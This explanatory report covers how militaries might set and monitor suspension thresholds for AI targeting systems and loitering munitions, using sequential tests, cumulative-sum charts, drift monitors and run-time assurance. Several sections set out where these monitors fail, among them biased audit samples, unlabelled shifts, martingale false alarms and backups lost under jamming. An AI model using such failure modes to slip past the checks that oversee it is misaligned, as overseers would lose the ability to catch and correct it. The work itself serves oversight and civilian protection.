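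The reports give no score for soldiers looking at snowy images. Snow makes tanks harder for people to see too. If the soldiers' score also fell, Maven's disadvantage in snow might be smaller than the 54 points between 84 and 30.

Snow was one of several conditions that reduced performance. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

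A recognition rate measures only some of a system's mistakes. If software finds 30 percent of the tanks, we know that it misses 70 percent, but not how often it labels a tractor as a tank. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went to Ukraine. Over an area ten kilometres on each side, that would be 1,000 false alarms for analysts to reject. False alarms are the more dangerous error for the loitering munition, so its 6 percent threshold covers wrong engagements but not missed tanks.

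Maven has changed since then. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 its algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that the Americans gathered more satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight. It is unclear whether the tests behind the 30 percent figure came before or after that work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, and that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. It gives no recognition rates, and the number of targets struck does not measure how accurately the system recognizes them. The 30 percent figure is best read as a result for one generation of models, so anyone setting a limit today needs new tests.

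### Four kinds of threshold

Some events are so serious that one is enough to ground the fleet. The brigade might list an attack on friendly troops, on a marked ambulance or on a school, as at Minab in Iran, where the cause is still in dispute. This kind of threshold needs no statistics and is easy to understand, but the list has to be short. At the accepted rate of 2 percent wrong engagements, a fleet has about an 87 percent chance of at least one in 100 attacks. If any wrong engagement grounded the fleet, the officials would have approved a weapon they should expect to ground almost at once.

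An error-rate threshold is for mistakes that are tolerable one at a time. The brigade's is 6 percent, and the officials also have to state the period it covers. Suppose the fleet makes 300 checked attacks with six wrong engagements, and then snow falls and five of the next 50 are wrong. The error rate over all 350 attacks is still only about 3 percent, but over the last 50 it is 10 percent. A threshold based on all attacks since fielding becomes less sensitive to recent errors the longer the weapon is in service. A short window reacts faster but is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance, so the choice of window depends on how the brigade estimates the error rate.

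A false assumption can also be a threshold, even when nobody has seen an error. Most of the rows in the register work this way. If snow is lying on the fields, the munition stops attacking that morning, even if it has not yet hit a tractor by mistake. The brigade acts this early because errors can take weeks to discover, especially behind enemy lines. This means it will sometimes restrict a munition that was working well, so the required action should usually be a restriction together with a quick test. Some false assumptions may also be material changes that require a new formal review under the rules already described, and the register can mark those rows.

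The last kind is an expiry date, as in the Coons-Reed bill. The approval ends unless somebody renews it, which helps even with assumptions that nobody can measure. Tradewind AI's checklist has something loosely similar, a retirement plan with conditions under which a system automatically leaves service. Officials should base the expiry date on the fastest change they expect. Excalibur's hit rate collapsed between January and August, so ninety days might suit that munition better than the bill's three years.

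Expiry dates have their own weaknesses. Officials can start renewing approvals without thinking, and an approval can lapse during a battle because the official who must renew it is travelling. Requiring an up-to-date register with each renewal helps with the first problem. For the second, officials can decide beforehand that a lapsed approval restricts the munition to areas without civilians rather than grounding it.

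The kinds of threshold work best together because each can miss problems. If the weather officer fails to report the snow, the error rate should eventually reveal the problem. If the brigade is checking too few attacks for the error rate to show it, a grave event might, but only after terrible harm. Even if nothing happens, someone must still review the system at the expiry date.

### Ranking hazards by severity and probability

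Officials also need a way to decide which rows should have the strictest limits. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by combining how bad an accident could be with how likely it is.

Severity has four categories. An accident that could kill or permanently and totally disable somebody is catastrophic. One that could cause permanent partial disability, or put at least three people in hospital, is critical. One that could injure somebody badly enough to miss at least one day of work is marginal, and anything less is negligible. Each category also has limits for financial loss and environmental damage.

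Engineers then judge how likely the accident is during the life of one item. The standard describes the levels in words and offers example figures in an appendix:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10 percent or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 to 10 percent) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
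| Occasional (0.1 to 1 percent) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001 to 0.1 percent) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001 percent) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it before anyone is exposed to it. The table also shows why a rare event can justify its own threshold. An attack on friendly troops might be remote, but the risk is still serious because such an attack could kill.

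The table is much less useful for deciding when to stop. Each munition makes only one attack in its life. A wrong engagement could kill somebody, which makes it catastrophic, and rates of 2 percent and 6 percent both fall in the "probable" band. The risk is therefore high at both rates, although the fleet is three times as dangerous at 6 percent. Even if only one wrong engagement in four killed anyone, the probabilities would be 0.5 and 1.5 percent, and the risk would still be high at both.

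Engineers can estimate how often a part will break from how often similar parts have broken, but, as the standard acknowledges, a new software function has no such history. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has over the hazard. A function that can cause a catastrophic accident without a person stepping in gets the most demanding analysis and testing. This is a sensible way to allocate effort before fielding, but once the munition is in use, the brigade needs a different rule for acting on doubtful evidence.

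### Weighing a needless stop against a late one

Suppose the brigade suspects that its fleet is degraded, meaning here that the true wrong-engagement rate has risen from 2 to 6 percent. Let p be the probability that the fleet is degraded.

The brigade can make two mistakes. It can suspend a sound fleet, which lets enemy tanks through and costs an amount Ls. Or it can continue with a degraded fleet, which causes more wrong engagements and costs Lc. Both amounts are measured against the right decision, so the right decision costs zero:

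| Decision | Fleet is sound (probability 1 − p) | Fleet is degraded (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Ls | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | Lc |

On average, then, suspending costs (1 − p) × Ls and continuing costs p × Lc. The brigade should suspend when continuing costs more:

p × Lc > (1 − p) × Ls

Adding p × Ls to both sides gives p × (Ls + Lc) > Ls, and dividing by Ls + Lc gives the rule:

p > Ls / (Ls + Lc)

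If Ls is 5 and Lc is 20, the limit is 5/25, or 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the average loss is 3.5 from suspending and 6 from continuing, so the brigade should suspend. At 0.1, the average loss is 4.5 from suspending and 2 from continuing, so it should continue.

The 6 percent is an error rate, and the 0.2 is a threshold for how likely the brigade thinks it is that the fleet has reached that rate. Under this rule, the brigade suspends the fleet once it sees more than a one in five chance that the fleet is degraded, without waiting for proof.

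Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so losses of 50 and 200 would give the same limit. The officials therefore don't have to put an absolute value on a life, but they still have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, including how to weigh a farmer's life against a soldier's, and no formula can settle that. The rule also doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful. If the crew can see that the target is a tractor, they must call off the attack whatever the value of p.

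The limit rises sharply when the fleet is protecting troops. Suppose that tanks are attacking an infantry company, no artillery is in range, and the munitions are its only defence. The loss from suspending a sound fleet might now be 30 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 30/50, or 0.6. The loss from continuing may also fall, because even a degraded fleet would stop some of the tanks. If Lc drops to 10, the limit becomes 0.75. In a crowded town, the limit falls. With Ls back at 5 and Lc at 95, the brigade should stop at a probability of 0.05.

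A restriction can be a better choice than either full operation or full suspension. Suppose that keeping the munitions away from villages causes only 1 unit of loss if the fleet is sound, and avoids 15 of the 20 units of loss if it is degraded. The restriction is then worth ordering once the probability that the fleet is degraded exceeds 1/16, or about 0.06. Suspending the whole fleet after that would add 4 units of loss if it is sound and avoid the remaining 5 if it is degraded, so the threshold for suspension is 4/9, or about 0.44. If engineers have not built the fleet so that its functions can be restricted separately, the only choice is between full operation and full suspension, and the threshold stays at 0.2.

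The rule is a simplification because it treats the fleet as either sound or degraded, when the true rate might be 4 percent. Its answer also depends on how accurately the two losses are estimated. The rule is useful mainly because using it requires people to state those estimates, so that others can dispute them.

### Comparing the munition with its replacement

A commander may object, often fairly, that the tanks will still be there after a suspension and that the brigade will attack them with something less accurate.

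Suppose the replacement is artillery, 3 percent of its attacks are wrong engagements, and nothing else matters for now. The munition's expected rate is 2 percent if it is sound and 6 percent if it is degraded, or 2 + 4p percent overall, where p is the probability that it is degraded. This exceeds artillery's 3 percent when p is above 0.25. The cost rule gives the same limit, because needlessly switching to artillery adds one wrong engagement per hundred attacks and keeping a degraded munition adds three. If artillery's rate were 5 percent, the limit would rise to 0.75. At 7 percent, suspending the fleet would add wrong engagements even if the brigade were certain that the munition was degraded.

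The choice of unit can reverse the result. If artillery needs three attacks to destroy a tank and the munition needs one, artillery's 3 percent becomes roughly nine wrong engagements for every 100 tanks destroyed, compared with six for the degraded munition. Wrong engagements also differ in harm, since a barrage of shells may hit a whole farmyard where a small munition would hit one tractor. The officials should probably compare civilian harm per tank destroyed, if they can get the data.

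A comparison between a machine and a human has to use the task that the unit needs done, because noticing a person quickly and identifying a tank accurately are different skills. People tend to assume that they know how such comparisons will turn out. Kraus quotes a Maven team member as claiming that "The machine can't be worse than a human." *Point, click, destroy* describes one case that seems to support this. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. But the reported tank scores of 84 and 60 percent point the other way, and Kraus also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

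To answer the commander's objection, the officials should set the threshold by comparing the munition with what the unit would actually use the next day, not with a perfect weapon or an imaginary barrage chosen to make the munition look good. The register should name that replacement and give its wrong-engagement rate, counted in the same way as the munition's. Many armies may not have this figure for their artillery because nobody has had a reason to collect it. In that case, the officials can use a high and a low estimate and see whether the decision changes. If it does, measuring the artillery's accuracy may be as useful as testing the munition again.

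By this reasoning, a suspension threshold of 6 percent looks lenient when artillery's rate of wrong engagements is 3 percent. The gap is defensible only because the brigade will check few attacks. In 50 attacks, a 2 percent rate would produce about one wrong engagement and a 3 percent rate one or two, so the brigade could not tell the two rates apart. If it could check thousands of attacks, it should set a lower threshold.

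The officials also have to set these numbers before the munition enters service. After a bad week, a commander who depends on the weapon can always argue that artillery would be worse, while a minister responding to the bombing of a school can argue that no risk is acceptable. Either may be right, but nobody will be judging the evidence calmly by then, and the number will tend to suit whoever chooses it.

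Limits set in advance can still vary by situation. The brigade could set a limit of 0.2 where artillery is in range and 0.6 where infantry under armoured attack have no alternative, and describe each situation in writing. A commander who wants the higher limit would then have to report that no artillery is in range, and somebody could check this against the artillery unit's own log.

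## Detecting degradation from field data

The brigade has agreed to suspend its fleet if the wrong-engagement rate rises from the accepted 2 percent to 6 percent, but it cannot measure the true rate directly. It has to use adjudicated outcomes, which arrive a few at a time and are sometimes weeks old, to judge whether the fleet has changed. This process is slower than the checks a munition can run on itself in flight, and it concerns the whole fleet.

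### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the brigade checks 300 attacks and finds no wrong engagements. The true rate could still be 1 percent, because a fleet with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of 300 correct outcomes in a row (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent

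Dividing three by the number of outcomes gives nearly the same answer. After 50 outcomes with no errors, the upper bound is just under 6 percent, which barely rules out the rate at which the officials would suspend the fleet. Ruling out 2 percent, the rate the officials accepted, takes 149 outcomes with no errors. If one of the 50 outcomes is an error, the observed rate is 2 percent, but the upper bound is about 9 percent.

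A simple rule would suspend the fleet when the last 50 outcomes include at least three errors, or 6 percent. In any one batch of 50, a sound fleet has an 8 percent chance of reaching three errors, and a degraded fleet has a 42 percent chance of staying below three. Repeated checks make false alarms much more likely. Over ten separate batches, a sound fleet would have a better than even chance of being suspended at least once.

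Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model if someone keeps repeating it. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of software that grades language models, measured this effect by repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation on two datasets in which nothing had changed. The test raised false alarms in 75 percent of runs on one dataset and 67 percent on the other.

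### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, originally for quality control in factories. His test keeps a running score, which anyone may check after every outcome because the limits set on the score already allow for repeated checks.

The brigade first names the two rates it wants to tell apart, 2 and 6 percent. It then chooses how often it will tolerate each mistake. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the fleet is sound, and a 10 percent chance of missing the problem if the fleet is degraded. These choices determine everything else:

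- A wrong engagement adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.099 to the score, because it is three times as likely in a degraded fleet.
- A correct outcome changes the score by ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042, because it is slightly less likely in a degraded fleet.
- The alarm sounds at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.
- The test ends in the fleet's favour at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

The score starts at zero. If three of the first 12 outcomes are wrong, it reaches 3 × 1.099 − 9 × 0.042 = 2.92, and the alarm sounds. If the third error comes at the thirteenth outcome instead, the score falls just short of the alarm threshold. Four errors within 40 outcomes are also barely enough to trigger the alarm. A fleet that makes no errors passes after 55 outcomes.

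At a true rate of 6 percent, the score rises by an average of 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267 per outcome. The test ends at the upper limit 90 percent of the time and at the lower limit 10 percent of the time, so the average final score is 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0267 gives about 89 outcomes. This is Wald's approximation, which ignores that the last error usually carries the score past the limit. Allowing for that, the average is closer to 100. For a sound fleet, the same approximation gives about 106 outcomes.

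If analysts check half the attacks, the brigade would need 178 attacks to get 89 checked outcomes. It would use nearly half of its 400 munitions before the alarm. About 11 of the 178 attacks would be wrong, compared with three or four from a sound fleet.

Under the cost rule from the previous section, the brigade can restrict the fleet long before it has grounds to suspend it. A score of 2.89 means that the record is 18 times as likely if the fleet is degraded as if it is sound. Suppose the officials began with a 5 percent suspicion that the fleet was degraded. In the earlier example, keeping the munitions away from villages was justified once the probability of degradation reached about 0.06, and one error in the first 21 outcomes would be enough to reach that level. Moving from that restriction to full suspension required a probability of 0.44, which would take a score of 2.72, close to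 Wald's limit.

### Page's chart for a fleet that starts healthy

Wald's test suits a fleet that is either sound or degraded from the first day. The munition was sound in summer and may fail in January, so its good summer record would delay the winter alarm. Suppose the brigade has kept adding to Wald's score over 200 checked outcomes with four errors, exactly the accepted rate. The score is now about −3.8. After the snow falls, it has to climb 6.7 points to reach the alarm, which would take around 250 outcomes, compared with about 108 from zero.

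E. S. Page, a Cambridge statistician, published the remedy in 1954. His cumulative-sum chart uses the same points but never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this outcome)

A long healthy record therefore does not offset the fleet's later errors. The brigade can keep the chart on paper by dividing all the points by 0.042, so that each error adds 26 points, each correct outcome subtracts one, and Wald's limit of 2.89 becomes 69.

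Page's chart has no verdict of "sound", so it runs until it alarms, and any limit will eventually produce a false alarm. The brigade therefore can't ask for a 5 percent chance of one. It chooses instead how long it wants to go between false alarms, on average, which engineers call the in-control average run length. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Limit in points | Checked outcomes before a false alarm (true rate 2 percent) | Checked outcomes before a real alarm (true rate 6 percent) |
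|---|---|---|
| 50 | 440 | 60 |
| 69 | 1,200 | 88 |
| 100 | 5,200 | 138 |

These averages assume that the outcomes are independent and that the chart is at zero when the fault begins. If the brigade checks ten attacks a week, a limit of 69 gives a false alarm about every two years and catches the fault in about nine weeks. A brigade with good artillery in reserve can tolerate the more frequent false alarms that come with the lower limit. A brigade whose infantry depend on the munitions might prefer a limit of 100, but it would then have another five weeks of wrong engagements before the chart catches the fault.

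Smaller faults take longer to find. If the rate rises only to 4 percent, the chart with a limit of 69 needs about 200 outcomes to detect the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relationship for a different method, in which the expected delay varies inversely with the harm the change does.

### Results that arrive late or never

All this arithmetic assumes that the attacks somebody checks resemble the ones nobody checks. On a battlefield they often won't.

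Suppose that of 100 attacks, 20 look doubtful on the operator's video and 80 look successful. The analysts are busy, so they check the 20 doubtful attacks and assume the other 80 succeeded. In a sound fleet, two of the 100 attacks are wrong. If both look doubtful, the analysts find two errors in 20, or 10 percent, and raise a false alarm. In a degraded fleet, six attacks are wrong, but a burning tractor looks much like a burning tank from above, so five of the six may pass as successes. The analysts then find one error in 20, or 5 percent, which makes the degraded fleet look twice as good as the sound one.

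The direction of the bias depends on what prompts a check. Complaints from villagers raise the measured rate, and targets deep behind enemy lines, where nobody can visit the wreck, may lower it. The size of the bias in real strike records is unclear. The Excalibur figures had a similar problem, because observers could count only the impacts they saw.

The best remedy is an audit sample, a set of attacks chosen at random for checking, preferably before launch. Analysts outside the launching unit should put the same effort into each one, whatever the video shows. Suppose they check all 20 doubtful attacks and a random ten of the 80 that looked successful. Each error found among the ten then counts as eight. Averaged over many samples, this gives the correct total of six errors, but about half the time the ten will include none of the five errors hidden among the 80. The simplest approach is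 to run Page's chart on a random sample of all attacks and use the doubtful cases to investigate causes.

The brigade will be unable to check some of the chosen attacks. It should record these as unresolved, because counting them as correct would hide the cases it knows least about. If it resolves 50 of 100 attacks and finds one error, the error rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 1 to 51 percent. If the unresolved share grows, the brigade should give it a separate row in the assumption register.

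Late results are easier to handle because the brigade can enter outcomes in the order of the attacks and add the waiting time to the delay in the table. If adjudication takes three weeks, a fault that would have shown on the chart after nine weeks goes undetected for twelve.

### Watching inputs, confidence and sensors

Every flight produces some evidence that needs no adjudication: the munition's camera images, the model's confidence score for each target, and any mismatch between two sensors' readings. All three can reveal a change within hours, but none of them directly measures wrong engagements.

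Input monitoring compares recent images with the images from the tests, so it would detect snow on the first morning. But a model may still perform well on unfamiliar inputs. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) describes a model trained on Californian income data. Inputs from Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by a similar amount, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 percent in Washington DC and rose to 27.8 percent in South Dakota.

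The same thing happens with military images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor trained models to recognise targets in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They used a detector that flags an image as unfamiliar if the model's internal representation of it lies far from those of the training images. Across four copies of the model, the detector flagged 48 to 92 percent of the simulated images without noise, though the models classified these well. It flagged only 16 to 32 percent of real radar images taken from similar angles, on which the models did worse. The team concluded that unfamiliarity can't be used as a proxy for accuracy.

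A change in inputs is a good reason to check more attacks, but a poor reason to suspend a fleet unless officials have already decided that the approval does not cover the new condition, such as snow. Cao proposes using the inputs to decide when to check, and only the checked outcomes to raise an alarm. A programme that checks one case in every 100 may go another 99 cases after a fault begins before it produces any evidence of the fault. Cao proves that when checks are scarce, no schedule based only on past results can avoid a delay of this order, but one that also uses the inputs sometimes can.

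In Cao's experiments, on synthetic data and two tasks using American census-survey data, harmless changes in the inputs made the system request a check on nearly every case. A brigade using this method would need to cap the extra checks. Without a cap, the first snowfall would occupy all its analysts, even if the munition worked perfectly in snow.

What an input monitor can detect also depends on what it measures. A monitor of image brightness would detect snow but miss mesh cages. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure poorly matched to the coming change may have little or no power to detect it. The number of images compared at once also matters. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring tools on aerial photographs and found that they generally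 detected changes better with larger batches. It adds that slow detectors may be of limited use on drones, where decisions are needed quickly.

The model's own confidence is convenient to track because it is a single number, but it can be badly wrong even before anything changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs into vehicles and animals. Its scores were far too extreme. By the paper's fitted correction formula, a stated confidence of 99 percent in "vehicle" corresponded to a real chance of about 66 percent. The paper's method corrects the scores, then uses a version of Page's chart to detect when the corrected scores stop matching outcomes. This chart needs known outcomes too, so it makes better use of checked attacks but doesn't replace them. Without those checks, a fall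 in average confidence is only a hint of degradation, and confidence won't fall if a munition confidently mistakes hay trailers for tanks.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal some tricks that fool only one of them. A plywood tank may look real to an ordinary camera but show no engine heat on a thermal one. If the two cameras normally disagree about 3 percent of targets and this week they disagree about 15 percent, somebody should look at the footage. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a tractor with a warm engine under a tarpaulin may look like a tank on both cameras.

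Researchers have also tried to detect degradation without any checked outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method designed to raise an alarm only when a change increases a model's errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that such methods rest on assumptions about the model that are hard to verify. They instead use a second model to grade the unchecked cases, measure how far off its grades are on the few cases with true answers, and correct for the error.

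They tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, with one checked case and 15 unchecked cases at each step. The error rate passed the safe limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the checked cases raised it at about step 800. A method using no checked cases never raised it during the experiment. The second model cut the delay by a fifth, from about 200 steps to about 160, which is a useful but modest gain. The correction works only if the checked cases are a fair sample of the rest, so the biased strike records described above would push it towards the wrong answer.

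### Methods built for continuous checking

Wald's and Page's methods require someone to specify acceptable and unacceptable error rates in advance. Newer methods assume less about the form the fault will take and still limit false alarms, no matter how often someone checks the data.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes an influential early method. It uses the original test data to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. As outcomes arrive from the field, it calculates a lower bound on the current error rate, using a formula that stays valid however often the data are checked. An alarm sounds only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a margin the users have agreed to tolerate, so harmless changes shouldn't trigger it. The method also works when results arrive late or in batches.

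In one experiment, researchers blurred, shifted or scribbled on images of handwritten digits. Only shifting the digit sideways consistently hurt the model's performance enough to set off the alarm, though to a person it looks like the least serious of the three changes. An officer who judges by eye which battlefield changes matter could similarly dismiss one that degrades the system.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called a weighted conformal martingale. For each new outcome, the method calculates how unusual the model's error is compared with its earlier errors. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the unusual errors will keep coming. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 units, so reaching 100 is a suitable alarm.

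The weighting is meant to prevent alarms over harmless changes. If the new cases include more snow, the method gives more weight to the earlier snowy cases. A second gambler bets on the inputs alone. If both gamblers win, the inputs have probably moved too far from anything in the earlier data. If only the first wins, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. This could happen if farmers started driving surplus army vehicles.

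With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 outcomes on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for the 2021 method. Unweighted martingales were about as fast, so the weighting did not explain the speed. The advantage also shrank when the researchers controlled the average time between false alarms, as Page's chart does. On the bicycle-hire data, the two approaches then took about 155 outcomes each. A later revision of the paper added a missing assumption to one theorem but did not affect the experiments.

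Han and Qu (2026) give a more serious warning in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*. They attached a martingale monitor to software that corrects forecasts of things like weather, traffic and electricity use. On artificial data with independent scores, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one run out of 60. On the real data, with no errors added, it raised one in all 135 runs, although about seven at most would be expected under the textbook guarantee. Real data may contain real changes, so they also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The guarantee assumes that the order of the scores doesn't matter, but the system's own adjustments had made each score depend on earlier ones.

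In one case, the automatic response to the alarms made the forecasts about 12 times worse than leaving the software alone. Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data known to be clean and reporting how often it raises an alarm. A brigade could do this with little effort, using records from the summer, before letting the monitor restrict anything.

None of these experiments used combat records. The 2021 work had some US Army funding but used simulated data, digits and photographs. Prinster and colleagues used data on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, as well as photographs. Rainey and colleagues used military radar images, but as fixed collections rather than a stream of results from the field. The numbers of outcomes above are therefore a guide to which method is faster, but cannot be used to predict how soon a brigade would notice a faulty munition.

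### Pooling units and watching for rare errors

One brigade will rarely have enough checked outcomes, so it makes sense to pool its records with those of other brigades that use the same munition. Four brigades together would reach 88 checked outcomes in about a quarter of the time. Pooling works for a fault that affects every copy, such as a bad software update.

Pooling data across brigades works badly for detecting a local fault. If one brigade is fighting in snow with a 10 percent error rate and three others have 2 percent, the pooled rate is 4 percent, which is below the alarm limit. Each brigade should keep its own chart and also contribute to a shared one. Since every outcome then enters two charts, false alarms could become up to twice as frequent, and the limits may need to rise a little. A new software version should start a new chart, because the old record describes a different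 product.

Outcomes also come in clusters. Three munitions that hit the same farmyard on the same afternoon add 3.3 to Wald's score, enough for an alarm, because the score counts each hit as independent evidence about the fleet. But the hits may share a single cause, such as one decoy. The officials should decide in advance whether to count such a cluster once on the chart and investigate it separately.

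The gravest errors are too rare to monitor with any of these charts. Suppose the officials would accept at most one attack in 1,000 being on an ambulance. Showing that the fleet meets this standard would take about 3,000 attacks with none on an ambulance, but the brigade has only 400 munitions. A single grave event therefore has its own threshold.

Near misses are more common and can give earlier warning. Suppose operators normally call off one attack in 20 because the munition has chosen a civilian target, and the share rises to one in five. With the same error tolerances as before, Wald's test would detect the change in about 20 flights, without anyone having to inspect a wreck. The call-off rate also depends on operators paying attention, so a fall may mean only that they are tired. In its checklist, Tradewind AI asks American programmes to add near misses to a shared incident repository,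 which would let other units learn from them.

### Re-testing on a fixed reference set

The brigade can also run the fielded software every month on a stored set of images with known answers. Since the images never change, any change in the software's answers must come from the software or the equipment that runs it. If technicians show the images to the munition's own camera, the test also checks for a scratched lens or a failing sensor.

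Comparing the field error rate with the reference score helps most in working out the cause of a fault. If the field error rate rises while the reference score stays the same, the enemy, the weather or the crews' habits have probably changed. If the reference score falls just after an update, the update is the first possible cause to check.

A good score on the reference set is weak evidence of performance in conditions the set leaves out. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to find and fill such gaps with generated images. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), written for American defence evaluators, explains that more images reduce random variation, but that a set with too little variety is still likely to give an estimate that is too high or too low, and evaluators won't know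 which. A thousand pictures of summer fields, for example, would measure summer performance precisely but leave winter performance untested.

The brigade should therefore keep one part of the set unchanged, for comparison over time, and add a second part from the audit sample as snow and cages appear. It should report the two scores separately and keep both parts away from the supplier, who might otherwise train the model on them. Good scores on both parts would not be enough to end a suspension, because ending one requires wider tests.

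The people who judge the outcomes can change too. If a stricter analyst takes over, the recorded error rate may rise even though the munition hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* addresses this problem for software that grades other software. For human analysts, the brigade could slip old footage with settled answers into their work and see whether their judgements have changed.

Planning software needs a different reference test because it may give several acceptable answers to the same problem. Richard and colleagues suggest running such a system many times on the same scenario before fielding and recording how much its behaviour normally varies. Later runs outside that range would be a sign of drift. They caution that a good overall success rate can hide severe instability in one part of the task, so reviewers should also check whether a supply planner that usually reaches the right depot sometimes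 routes lorries through a minefield.

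## Automatic limits while a system is operating

A chart that needs weeks of adjudicated outcomes is too slow to stop an attack already under way. Diving at 40 metres per second, the hypothetical munition covers its last 400 metres in ten seconds. The operator may have time to call off the attack if the radio link is working, but headquarters will hear about it only afterwards. Engineers therefore have to build some limits into the munition itself, and officials have to approve them before launch.

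### A simple monitor for complicated software

The usual method is run-time assurance, in which a small, separately tested program called the monitor checks stated conditions while the complicated software runs. If a condition fails, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup, so nobody has to prove that the complicated software always behaves well. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to control designs of the late 1990s and quote an early description of it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

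The standards body ASTM sets out the method for uncrewed aircraft in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It calls for four tested parts:

- An input manager rejects readings that are impossible or that contradict one another.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits.
- A recovery function supplies safe commands, such as a turn away from danger.
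- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

Suppose the munition must never fly over a certain village. The edge of the village is the outer limit, and crossing it counts as a failure. The recovery function has to take over earlier, at an inner limit that ASTM calls the trigger threshold. If detecting the problem takes the monitor half a second, switching takes another half second and turning takes five seconds, the munition could travel up to 240 metres in that time. The inner limit must therefore be at least 240 metres outside the village, plus a margin for wind and position errors. ASTM requires designers to quantify these delays. It also advises them to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, because a very wide margin would cause many needless turns.

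This protection exists only where some monitor can detect the fault and some recovery function can deal with it:

covered conditions = (conditions a monitor can check) ∩ (conditions a recovery function can handle)

If the monitor depends on satellite navigation, jamming removes the protection. Designers must add another way of checking position or forbid flights where jamming is likely. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the monitor and backup need the same level of assurance as the function they limit. An army therefore can't make a lethal function safe by adding a lightly tested monitor.

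Designers also need to choose the backup action carefully. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping at once can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing or holding a hazardous object. A munition that cut its motor would fall with its warhead. A better backup would be to climb, circle over open ground and, if necessary, come down in a field that officials chose beforehand.

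### Results from flight

The best record of run-time assurance in service comes from the F-16 fighter. When its automatic ground-collision system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

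In these cases the system overrode human pilots, not AI. One of its requirements would be dangerous in an autonomous weapon. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system must not start a recovery if one of its supporting subsystems has failed. That makes sense when a pilot can keep flying, but a munition with no operator should lose permission to attack if the equivalent part fails.

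Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on a modified F-16. Their software mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the predicted safety margin and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. If β is 1, the backup has about 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero.

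Over five flights in September 2024, the aircraft completed all 14 test points, although the pilot was trying to break the limits. It stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of the aircraft's controls. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The US Air Force funded the work, and Singletary heads a company that is commercialising such systems. The software can supervise an AI pilot, but a human flew the aircraft in these tests.

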